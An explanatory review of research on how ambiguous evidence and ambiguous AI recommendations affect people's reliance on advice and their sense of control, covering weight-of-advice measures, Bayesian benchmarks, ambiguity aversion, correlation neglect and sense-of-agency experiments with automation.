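# How ambiguous evidence and ambiguous AI recommendations affect people's sense of control and their reliance on advice

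## What do ambiguous evidence, ambiguous recommendations and perceived control mean?

Many people now make the final decision after a computer program has suggested an answer. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a bank employee decides whether a flagged payment is fraud. Researchers in psychology, economics and human-computer interaction study how people use this kind of advice, and some of them look at what happens when the evidence about the case or the advice itself is unclear. Either kind of ambiguity could change how far the person follows the program and how much the person feels in control of the decision.

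Cue ambiguity is the degree to which the evidence about a case supports more than one answer. A cue is a piece of that evidence, such as the lines around the eyes when someone judges from a photograph whether a person is over 21. If the photograph is blurred, what the viewer can see fits both answers, so the cues are ambiguous even if a program plainly suggests "over 21". Recommendation ambiguity is the degree to which advice leaves open what it recommends or how far a person can trust it. If the photograph is sharp but the program suggests "possibly over 21", only the recommendation is ambiguous.

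No published experiment appears to vary the ambiguity of the evidence and the ambiguity of the recommendation independently and then measure both people's sense of control and their use of the advice. The existing findings come from separate lines of research with different tasks and measures, so conclusions drawn from combining them depend heavily on which findings concern the same concepts.

### Unclear advice

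*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice as communication about a future decision that is intended, or appears intended, to guide it. This definition excludes programs that act on their own or that act until a human overrides them, so with an AI adviser, no action is taken until the person decides.

Such an adviser can be unclear in several ways. It can give one answer with a low confidence score. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), for example, participants sorted photographs by US city and saw the AI's answer next to a percentage and a coloured bar showing its confidence. The adviser can also use vague words. "Probably over 21" might mean a 55 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. If asked for the person's exact age, the program could give a range, such as 19 to 26, or list two or three possible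 ages without choosing one.

A recommendation can also be ambiguous because the user doesn't know its reliability, meaning how often the adviser is right, even though the message itself may be clear. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used almost the same age task as the one described above in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unknown rule that produces the advice). In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a face, stated how likely it was that the person was over 21, read a program's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. The experimenters told roughly half of the 377 participants nothing about the program. The others learned how its makers had trained it, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people who were in fact over or under 21.

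Kovach and colleagues also point out that economists have studied an ambiguous source and an ambiguous message in separate experiments. When a program with a long public record gives an ambiguous message, such as "possibly over 21", a user can look up how often "possibly" turned out to be right. The user can't do this when the source is ambiguous because the program has no record, even if its message is a clear "over 21".

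An adviser's accuracy is separate from its stated confidence. A program can answer "over 21" with 99 percent confidence and be right half the time. The city-photograph study separated the two by giving people AI that was overconfident or underconfident relative to its real accuracy. People seem to respond to each differently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence shifted users' beliefs about whether an answer was correct, while the accuracy they observed had the stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

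It is also easy to confuse not knowing how a program works with not knowing how reliable it is. A user may know that a program is right nine times in ten without knowing how it works, or understand its method well without having seen its track record. The two groups in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues differed in both kinds of knowledge, so a difference in their responses would not show which one mattered.

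### Unclear evidence

Blur is the simplest form of cue ambiguity, and a better camera would help with it. A sharp photograph can still be ambiguous if the person looks exactly 21, or if the face looks young while the clothes and setting suggest someone older.

Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, tested each of these difficulties in a separate experiment. Participants played 30-second computer games in which they moved a box with a mouse to catch some falling symbols and avoid others. In the first experiment, visual noise covered the symbols but not the box, so players could still follow their own movements clearly. In the second, some symbols were hard to assign to either category. The third surrounded a symbol with others that called for the opposite response, such as an M to catch between two Cs to avoid. This third experiment only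 roughly represents conflicting evidence, because the surrounding letters pulled players towards the wrong response but gave no information about what the middle letter was.

Other questions have more than one defensible answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer however much evidence a person collects. Researchers do not always distinguish these questions from those with ordinary uncertainty. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) put subjective and uncertain judgements into one category, with stock forecasts and ratings of service providers as examples. A stock forecast eventually proves right or wrong, though too late to help with the decision, while a rating may never have a right answer. A result for the combined category could therefore come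 from either kind of judgement.

### Control, and the feeling of control

Perceived control is a person's belief or feeling that they determine the decision and its result, whether or not they do. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, notes that people can feel in control when they have no objective control at all, and that this illusion is common when people use machines. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) gives the example of gamblers who bet more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. People can also feel less control than they have. A doorkeeper with full authority to overrule the age program may approve its suggestions all evening and come to feel that the program controls who gets in.

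In the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied one form of perceived control, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing one's actions and their effects. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides it into three levels. Suppose the viewer of the photograph settles on "over 21", presses a key, and a door opens. Decision-level agency is the experience of having made up one's own mind, action-level agency is the experience of pressing the key oneself, and outcome-level agency is the experience of having made the door open. Kong argues that decision-level agency can occur without movement, for instance when someone deliberately refrains from acting.

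Kong's division is a conceptual proposal without new data, but it is useful here because advice affects the decision. A program that suggests "over 21" doesn't change how the finger or the door works. Yet by Kong's account, most experiments have measured agency over outcomes, fewer over actions, and almost none over decisions. Kong also separates agency over decisions from confidence. Someone who guesses at a badly blurred face may doubt the answer but be sure that the guess was their own.

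The most direct way to measure agency is to ask people about it. In the game by Sidarus and colleagues, players moved a slider between "No Control" and "Full Control" after each round. They rated their own performance on a second slider, so the researchers could check whether a drop in felt control was just a sense of having played badly. Didion and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 4, how much they felt they had caused a character on the screen to move. The first question is about control over a whole game and the second is about authorship of one movement, so neither covers whether the decision was the person's own. Ratings also reflect what people think about before they answer, including how they would like to appear.

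Researchers have used temporal binding as an implicit measure of agency, which doesn't require asking people about control. When people press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than an equal gap between two events they did not cause. Suppose the real gap is 450 milliseconds, and a participant estimates 380 after pressing the key voluntarily and 420 when an experimenter pushes the participant's finger down. The binding effect is the 40-millisecond difference between the two estimates. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) insist on this comparison in *The sense of agency in near and far space*. People misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so the 70 milliseconds by which the first estimate falls short of the real gap can't be taken as the binding effect. Didion and colleagues did not meet this standard, because they had no passive keypress for comparison and instead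 tested whether estimation errors differed from zero.

Researchers also dispute whether a properly measured binding effect depends on intentional action, as was originally proposed. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* notes that binding also occurs when people only observe an action, and the experiments in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* produced it with mechanical causes. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to match what participants perceived with and without an intentional action, and found binding of the same size in both cases. Kong and colleagues had participants press a key to switch on a virtual light bulb, either voluntarily or with the experimenter pressing their finger down. Both kinds of keypress produced binding compared with a light that came on after a purely visual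 event, but the analysis favoured no difference between the two.

Defenders of the measure reply that binding is systematically larger for voluntary than for passive movements, but this difference disappeared in the two virtual-reality experiments. For now, the critics' view seems stronger. Binding probably reflects a perceived causal link, which may or may not come with a feeling of agency. Predictability may also produce binding, and clear advice could make an outcome more predictable, so stronger binding after clear advice might be unrelated to who felt in charge. Ratings and binding also sometimes disagree within a single experiment.

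### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so people can trust a program they ignore or follow one they distrust. In the standard procedure, a person answers, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) had 89 participants estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, see a program's estimate, and answer again (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). The first answer is essential because if someone sees the suggestion "over 21" straight away and then says "over 21", nobody can tell whether the program made any difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of which collected a first answer.

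When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. In the experiments of *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people estimated how many people were in a photograph and received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. Say that someone's first estimate is 400, the algorithm says 600, and the final estimate is 500:

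weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (500 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that the person adopted it outright.

A weight of advice of 0.5 does not by itself show over-reliance. Over-reliance means following advice when the person's own evidence and the adviser's reliability do not warrant it, and the weight measures neither. If a photograph contains 520 people, and the person's first estimate is off by 120 and the algorithm's by 80 in the opposite direction, the average of the two is off by only 20. Averaging two independent estimates usually helps in this way, which is why Bailey and colleagues regard a weight of 0.5 as a rational use of advice. Across 129 datasets, people mostly gave advice less weight than that, moving 32, 37 or 48 percent of the way towards it depending on whether the description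 of the adviser suggested low, neutral or high quality. A weight close to 1 is sensible if the algorithm has come within ten people of the truth in a hundred earlier photographs while the person has usually missed by a hundred, but even 0.2 is too high if the algorithm picks numbers at random.

Averages also hide how people's use of advice varies from one trial to the next. Love and colleagues give the example of a person who ignores the advice on 70 percent of trials and adopts it completely on the rest. The person's mean weight is 0.3, though they never compromised between the advice and their own view. Similarly, the family doctors in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* ignored the algorithm altogether in 29 percent of responses, though their average weight of 0.54 looks like an even split between their own view and the algorithm's.

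The weight of advice formula also requires numerical advice, and vague advice may not include a number. "More likely Over 21", for example, does not specify a percentage. Kovach and colleagues therefore measured how far beliefs moved in the recommended direction, which cannot be converted directly into a weight of advice.

When people choose between fixed answers, researchers count cases instead. The formulas below come from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and, for over-reliance, from *Are You Really Sure?* (2024).

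| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, out of all answers | Whether the person would have said the same anyway |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the advised answer, out of all initial disagreements | Whether the advice was right |
| Over-reliance, as usually counted | Wrong final answers after wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | Whether the advice caused the error |
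| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | How people treat wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, out of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | How people treat right advice |

The usual count of over-reliance can mislead. Suppose the viewer wrongly thinks that a 19-year-old is over 21, the program makes the same mistake, and the viewer keeps the answer. The formula records over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. The two relative measures leave out such cases, as Raees and Papangelis show by setting out all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. A more serious problem remains even when the person does switch. If the photograph is blurred and the program is right 95 percent of the time, a sensible person follows the program and is sometimes wrong as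 a result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count as over-reliance only what exceeds the reliance of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. The usual count cannot be used for moral or personal questions with several defensible answers, because nobody can say which advice was wrong.

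## How far should a person follow advice when the evidence or the advice is unclear?

To judge whether someone relied too much on advice, a researcher needs to know what an ideally rational person would have done with the same information. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, provides this benchmark by specifying how much a belief should change given new evidence.

### Weighing advice against one's own evidence

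Suppose a doorkeeper has to judge whether a visitor is over 21, and half of all visitors are. The visitor's age is hard to tell from their face, and the doorkeeper thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the visitor is over 21. A program that is right 80 percent of the time, for both age groups, then recommends "under 21".

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The face gives odds of 0.60 / 0.40 in favour of "over 21". The program recommends "under 21" for 20 percent of people who are over 21 and 80 percent of those who are under, so an "under 21" recommendation multiplies those odds by 0.20 / 0.80. This step assumes the program's errors are independent of the doorkeeper's.

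odds of "over 21" = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.375

probability of "over 21" = 0.375 / 1.375 = 27 percent

The doorkeeper should follow the program, but that changes if the face is clearer or the program is worse. In each row below, the face looks more likely to be over 21, and the program recommends "under 21". The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the doorkeeper loses by choosing the less likely answer.

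| Own evidence for "over 21" | Program's reliability | Resulting probability of "over 21" | Better choice | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 80 percent | 27 percent | Follow the program | 45 points |
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 69 percent | Keep own answer | 38 points |
| 60 percent | 55 percent | 55 percent | Keep own answer | 10 points |
| 90 percent | 55 percent | 88 percent | Keep own answer | 76 points |

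With two possible answers and these assumptions, the doorkeeper should follow the program whenever its reliability is higher than the probability, based on the doorkeeper's own evidence, that the program's answer is wrong. As a face gets harder to read, that probability falls towards 50 percent, and eventually any program that is right more than half the time is worth following. It can therefore be reasonable to rely more on advice when cues are more ambiguous, and finding that people follow advice more on blurred photographs does not by itself show over-reliance. People seem to follow this pattern at least roughly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small exploratory analysis in which participants adopted a conflicting AI answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident and 36 percent when they were most confident.

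The same calculation applies to vague messages if they have a track record. If "possibly under 21" has been right 55 percent of the time, the doorkeeper should treat it as 55 percent reliable and usually ignore it. If the program's wording is just overly cautious, and its "possibly" has been right 80 percent of the time, the doorkeeper should give it the same weight as a plain "under 21" with that record.

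Blur can make the program less accurate too. Suppose a program is right on 90 percent of sharp photographs and 60 percent of blurred ones. If two thirds of its photographs are sharp, its makers can truthfully advertise that it is right 80 percent of the time. A doorkeeper who is 60 percent sure about a blurred photograph, and who trusts the advertised figure, would follow the program when it disagrees. But the program is right on only 60 percent of blurred photographs, so the two answers are equally likely to be correct. The argument for relying on advice when the evidence is unclear is therefore strongest when the program has something the person lacks, such as a better camera or a scan of the visitor's passport.

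When the answer is a number, the best weight of advice depends on the typical errors of the two sources. If their errors are independent and neither source tends to guess too high or too low,

best weight of advice = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If a person and an algorithm each estimate the size of a crowd, and both are typically off by 100, the person should move halfway towards the algorithm's estimate. If fog doubles the person's typical error but leaves the algorithm's unchanged, the person should move 80% of the way. Someone who first estimated 400 and received advice of 600 should then answer 560.

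The table also treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose that letting in someone under 21 is eight times as bad as turning away someone over 21. The doorkeeper should then admit a visitor only if the visitor is at least 89 percent likely to be over 21. A visitor who is 90 percent likely to be over 21 should get in. But if a program with a reliability of 55 percent then recommends "under 21", the probability falls to 88 percent, and the doorkeeper should turn the visitor away. Advice that is only slightly better than chance can therefore change which decision is right, so a researcher can't tell from reliability alone whether someone relied on the advice too much.

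How often a person follows advice is also a poor guide to how well they use it. Guo and colleagues compare the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer with the same share for an ideal decision-maker. If the four situations in the table come up equally often, an ideal doorkeeper follows the program in one quarter of them and is right 71 percent of the time. A doorkeeper who follows it only when the face is clear and the program is nearly worthless also follows it in one quarter of the situations, but is right 41 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, because the person fails to tell which cases the AI is better at. They measure it separately from the loss due to following advice too often or too rarely.

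Raees and Papangelis cite a more demanding definition of appropriate reliance: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This definition fits cases where the person could have spotted the error. It does not fit the errors that even the ideal doorkeeper makes with the hard-to-read visitor. When the doorkeeper and the program disagree about that visitor, the doorkeeper follows the program, which is right 80 percent of the time overall but wrong in 27 percent of these disagreements.

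### When the program's reliability is unknown

So far the doorkeeper has known how reliable the program is. With a new program, the doorkeeper might know only that it was right in between 65 and 95 percent of tests.

Economists call a situation risky if people know the probabilities and ambiguous if they don't. In the usual illustration, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No estimate of the unknown mixture can justify this, because if red is less likely to be drawn from the second urn, black must be more likely. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described such people as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. People face the same kind of ambiguity when they get advice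 from a new program and don't know how often it is right.

Suppose a person's face suggests a 75 percent chance that they are over 21, the program recommends "under 21", and a correct answer pays 1. If the program is 80 percent reliable, "under 21" is 57 percent likely and the doorkeeper should choose it. If the program's reliability could be anywhere from 65 to 95 percent, the probability of "under 21" ranges from 38 to 86 percent. The doorkeeper should reject the advice at the low end of that range and follow it at the high end.

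Someone who maximises expected payoff and thinks that the reliability averages 80 percent can ignore the width of the range. For a single decision, only the average matters, and "under 21" is still 57 percent likely. Other people care about the range itself, and economists often describe them with a rule called alpha-maxmin. Such a person values each option by mixing its worst and best cases, where alpha is the weight on the worst case:

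value = alpha × worst case + (1 − alpha) × best case

| Answer | Worst case | Best case | Value at alpha = 0.2 | Value at alpha = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Under 21" (follow) | 0.382 | 0.864 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| "Over 21" (reject) | 0.136 | 0.618 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The pessimist with an alpha of 0.8 values both answers less than the optimist does, but the gap between the answers is 0.25 at every alpha. Rejecting the program's advice means betting that it is wrong, which is exactly as ambiguous as betting that it is right. So a dislike of ambiguity gives the doorkeeper no reason to reject the advice if the only alternative is the opposite answer.

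Ambiguity can change the doorkeeper's decision if the doorkeeper can decline to choose, for instance by passing the visitor to a supervisor for a sure payoff of 0.5. When the reliability is known to be 80 percent, "under 21" is worth 0.57 and the doorkeeper follows the program. When the reliability is ambiguous, "under 21" is worth only 0.48 to someone with an alpha of 0.8, so that person declines. The switch from following to declining happens at an alpha of about 0.76. Ambiguity aversion has no effect in a forced choice between two answers, so an experimenter who wants to detect it has to let people decline. With numerical estimates, people can move part of the way towards the advice, and Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, uses the alpha-maxmin rule to predict that ambiguity-averse people will move less.

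In one set of experiments, people who could consult an AI of unknown reliability declined to answer questions much less often than people without AI. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes the experiments, in which the psychologist Valerio Capraro and coauthors asked participants about small visual details in films and let them decline to answer. Participants without AI declined 36 percent of the time, and those who could consult a model declined 6 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong, and across the experiments accuracy fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. These results don't refute the alpha-maxmin rule, since a participant who believed that the model was usually right had good reason to answer. But they suggest that people may not see an unfamiliar AI as ambiguous, in which case their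 dislike of ambiguity would not affect whether they answer.

It is also unclear whether a second source of ambiguity adds to the effect of the first. Van Straaten and Fahr, in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, analysed choices by 218 people who ranked either lotteries with fixed chances or products with customer ratings, whose credibility was uncertain. Some participants saw exact figures and others saw only bar charts. The difference between how people treated lotteries and ratings shrank when the figures were missing, although the researchers had expected it to stay the same. They concluded that people may perceive ambiguity as simply present or absent. If that also holds for advice, a vague recommendation might matter less to someone whose evidence is already unclear. This is only a guess, because nobody in the experiment received advice.

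### When the person and the program use the same evidence

The calculations above multiplied the odds from the two sources, which is correct only if the sources are independent given the true answer. A doorkeeper and a program that both judge age from the lines around the eyes tend to make the same mistakes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independence can matter. A disease affects 0.1 percent of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent, because the disease is so rare that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the patient independently, the probability is 83.1 percent.

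Suppose the AI relies on the same features of the scan as the doctor and always flags the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will still believe the figure is 83.1 percent. Economists had documented this error, called correlation neglect, in other settings, including financial decisions, before anyone applied the idea to AI advice.

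In most real cases, the person and the AI share some cues but not all. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures this overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In its model, if two equally capable sources each make the same answer 80 percent likely, that answer is 94 percent likely when they share no cues, 86 percent when they share half, and still 80 percent when they share all of them.

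In the model, how much a person should rely on an AI that shares their evidence depends on which of them is more capable. When they are equally capable, the ideal person discounts both sources by the same factor. If the two disagree, the better answer is the same as it would be without overlap, but the person should be less confident in it. Overlap is a reason to give the AI relatively less weight if it is weaker than the person, and relatively more if it is stronger. In the extreme case, where the AI has already used everything the person knows and more, its advice should replace the person's judgement because it already includes their view.

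Ideal use of an AI never makes a person less accurate on average, since they could always ignore it, but correlation neglect can. In the model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues, this can happen when the person otherwise trusts the AI fully, the AI is weak, and the person already has more than half of its cues. The loss is small. For example, if a worker is right 76 percent of the time alone, the AI is right 65 percent of the time, and the worker already knows nine tenths of the AI's cues, then under the model's formula the assisted worker is right 75 percent of the time. No other level of AI ability reduces accuracy noticeably more at that overlap. Correlation neglect affects people's confidence much more, as in the case of the doctor's 83 percent, and this matters most where confidence determines whether someone orders another test.

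MIT's own news report on this work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), presents it as a warning about AI that tells people what they already know. Its example is a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as proof that it is right. That warning comes from the mathematical model, whereas the data in the paper mostly show people relying on AI too little.

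Kong, Lyu and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 online workers in ChatBench, a dataset of multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent with AI, but workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it would have under the Bayesian benchmark. When a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the worker switched 70 percent of the time, while a simulated rule that picked the more likely answer followed the AI 92 percent of the time.

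The estimated overlap was only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. For people with as little trust as these workers, the model predicts harm from correlation neglect only when overlap is above about 86 percent. The overlap in the experiment was far below that level, so the experiment did not test the conditions the warning is about. The analysis ruled out complete correlation neglect, but the overlap was too small to establish how much of it workers noticed.

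The one-quarter figure also deserves some caution. The researchers estimated the strength of the AI's evidence on each question from how often the model answered it correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw the model's response but not this success rate, so a worker who sensibly treated every GPT-4o answer as about 88 percent reliable would seem to underweight its answers to questions it always gets right. For Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers, probably because workers could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

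A simpler comparison still points to under-reliance on GPT-4o. Workers with its help were right 85 percent of the time and GPT-4o alone 88 percent, so the workers would have done better by always accepting its answer. They may not have been able to know this, however. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's choices. Only 10 of those studies gave at least one group of participants enough information to work out the best choice.

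### Questions without a correct answer

Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for calling a decision flawed. Researchers must be able to check the decision against a true state of the world, and participants must know the rule for scoring it. Stock forecasts meet the first condition, and an adviser's past forecasts can show how reliable it is. The moral questions in ChatBench meet the first condition only because the test's makers marked one option as correct, so "too little reliance" in answering those questions means too little agreement with the answer key.

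Many questions that people ask an AI have no answer key. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent, an accuracy rate such as 80 percent has no meaning for the advice, so Bayes' rule can't show how much to rely on it. A researcher could substitute a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the person will regret the choice a year later. Bayes' rule could then serve as a benchmark, but the researcher would be assuming that avoiding regret is what matters, and the person might care more about duty. Without such a substitute, researchers can measure how much advice changes people's judgments, as one trial with professional analysts did, but they can't say whether people relied on it too much.

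## Does receiving automated advice lower the sense of control?

Automated advice may make people feel less in control, even though they still make the final decision. Researchers have mostly studied this feeling with machines that carry out part of a task rather than machines that only give advice. Automation lowered the sense of agency in some of these experiments and raised it in others, and the reasons for the difference help to predict how advice might affect it.

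### Expected and actual results

According to the retrospective account of agency, people see a result and then judge whether they caused it. In the best-known version, the comparator model, the brain predicts the effect of an action and then compares the prediction with what happens. If someone pushes a joystick left and a cursor moves left at once, the result matches the prediction and the person feels in control. The feeling weakens if the cursor lags or drifts right.

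People who reach a goal also seem to infer that they were in control, which Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) call goal-directed inference in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*. A machine that corrects a person's mistakes can therefore have two opposite effects. It moves the result away from what the person's own actions would have produced, which should weaken their sense of control, but closer to what they wanted, which should strengthen it.

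On this account, advice should do little to lower the sense of control. If a doorkeeper accepts the suggestion "over 21" and presses a key, the door opens as expected. Good advice might even make the doorkeeper feel more in control, because more decisions would turn out well. If advice does lower the sense of control, the cause is probably something before the keypress, such as the person doing less of the deciding.

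### Machines that take over part of the task

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no particular flying expertise to supervise a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel, and activate it with a button. The computer took over more of these steps from one condition to the next.

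| Condition | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automated choice | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automated choice and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds after activation, showing whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. At the end of each condition, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell and the estimated delays got longer with each step that the computer took over, meaning that temporal binding weakened. The estimates did not differ reliably at the shortest delay.

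The comparison most relevant to advice is between manual control and automated choice. Participants entered the heading and pressed the button in both conditions. The only difference was that the computer chose the heading in the automated condition, and both measures of agency were lower there. The comparator model has trouble explaining this, since the same keypress led to the same kind of message. Berberian and colleagues suggest that choosing and planning an action also contribute to the sense of agency.

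This does not yet show that advice lowers agency. Participants only had to enter the heading the computer had picked, not judge whether it was a good one. Each of the 13 people also gave only one rating per condition. A low rating for a manoeuvre the computer chose may simply be an accurate report of who did what.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different kind of help. In their experiment, 17 students steered a moving dot into a square by pressing two keys, and the dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored keypresses that would have turned it away. It ignored 31 to 50 percent of keypresses in these trials, depending on the delay, and only one student noticed the pattern.

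With delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, students rated their control higher when the computer helped. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no significant difference to their performance or their ratings. In a statistical model of the data, the help affected ratings only through better performance, which also suggests that students felt more in control because they performed better. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't prove that performance caused the ratings, since they measured both and controlled neither directly.

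Students' sense of control depended on more than their performance. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, they did about as well as they did unaided with a 100-millisecond delay, but they felt less in control, probably because the response still came later than they expected. Better performance seems to make up for having less input mainly when people can't easily tell which effects they caused.

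Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the level of automation at which further help stops increasing people's sense of control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without their knowledge, the computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. For example, if someone's own movements would have left the cursor 100 pixels off centre, 33 percent automation put it 67 pixels off, 95 percent put it 5 pixels off, and full automation put it exactly on the centre. Two groups of 30 people rated their control from 1 to 7.

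In Ueda and colleagues' study, participants rated their sense of agency significantly higher than under manual control only at 33 percent automation. Their ratings did not differ significantly from manual control at 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent, and were lower at 95 and 100 percent. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that automation boosted the sense of agency until it exceeded 90 percent. Even at full automation, participants rated their own performance far above the manual level. They could see that the cursor was doing well, but they no longer took this as a sign that they were controlling it.

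The comparator model may explain this. When the computer removes a third of an error, the cursor still moves roughly as the person intended, so the mismatch between joystick and cursor is hard to notice, and success can increase the person's sense of control. At 95 percent automation, the cursor stays on target even when the joystick strays far from it, so the mismatch is easy to notice.

These experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because Berberian and colleagues openly took steps away from people, while the other two teams left people steering and secretly improved the result. Help may not have to be secret to raise the sense of agency, since Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did so even though participants knew about it. The amount of help probably matters more. Didion and colleagues describe a study by Coyle and coauthors in which a little computer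 assistance preserved people's sense of agency, but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals.

Like the automated choice of heading, advice is visible and concerns what to do. But the person still performs every step of the task, as in the dot game, and may get better results.

### A partner that could step in

A machine can also affect how people feel without changing what their own actions do. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants watched a growing circle and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. Sometimes they played alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling cartoon face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to act on 30 percent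 of trials. The researchers analysed only the trials where participants stopped the circle themselves, so the keypress had the same effect whether or not Bobby was there.

Participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In the first experiment, which had 123 people in the final analysis, the average rating was 69 when people acted alone and 63 with Bobby. In the second, with 102 people, it was 72 alone and 62 with Bobby. Both drops are modest. The average in the second experiment was 70 when Bobby watched but could not act, so Bobby's mere presence made little difference. People in the first experiment still gave an average rating of 32 when they just watched the circle stop by itself and had no control.

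Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings by diffusion of responsibility, which also makes bystanders less likely to help in an emergency when others could help. Participants have to consider whether Bobby will act, which makes the decision harder, and they feel less responsible for the result afterwards.

Temporal binding changed in the opposite direction. Participants held down a key to reproduce the interval between the tone that marked their keypress and the circle's change of colour. In the first experiment, they reproduced an average of 98 percent of the real interval when alone and 91 percent with Bobby. In the second, the averages were 89 and 84 percent. Shorter reproductions mean stronger binding, which Le and colleagues interpret as a stronger implicit sense of agency. They suggest that stopping the circle is more of a choice when a person could have left it to Bobby, and earlier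 research had linked having more choice to stronger binding.

The evidence for the change in binding is much weaker than the evidence for the change in ratings. Le and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. Across the two experiments, the factor was above 1,000 for the ratings but only 3 for binding. When Bobby only watched, participants reproduced 87 percent of the interval, which did not differ reliably from either of the other conditions. It is therefore unclear whether binding strengthened because Bobby could act.

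### When ratings and binding disagree

Le and colleagues found that an artificial partner lowered the sense of agency as measured by ratings but raised it as measured by binding. Any claim that "control fell" therefore needs to specify which measure fell.

Le and colleagues think both measures are informative. In their view, ratings reflect a conscious judgement about responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind connects an action with its effect, which they treat as a background sense of having caused something. A person could then feel less in control while this background sense grew stronger. Critics of binding argue that it reflects only a perceived causal link. If they are right, the experiments still show that rated control fell, but the change in binding is weak evidence of how in control people felt.

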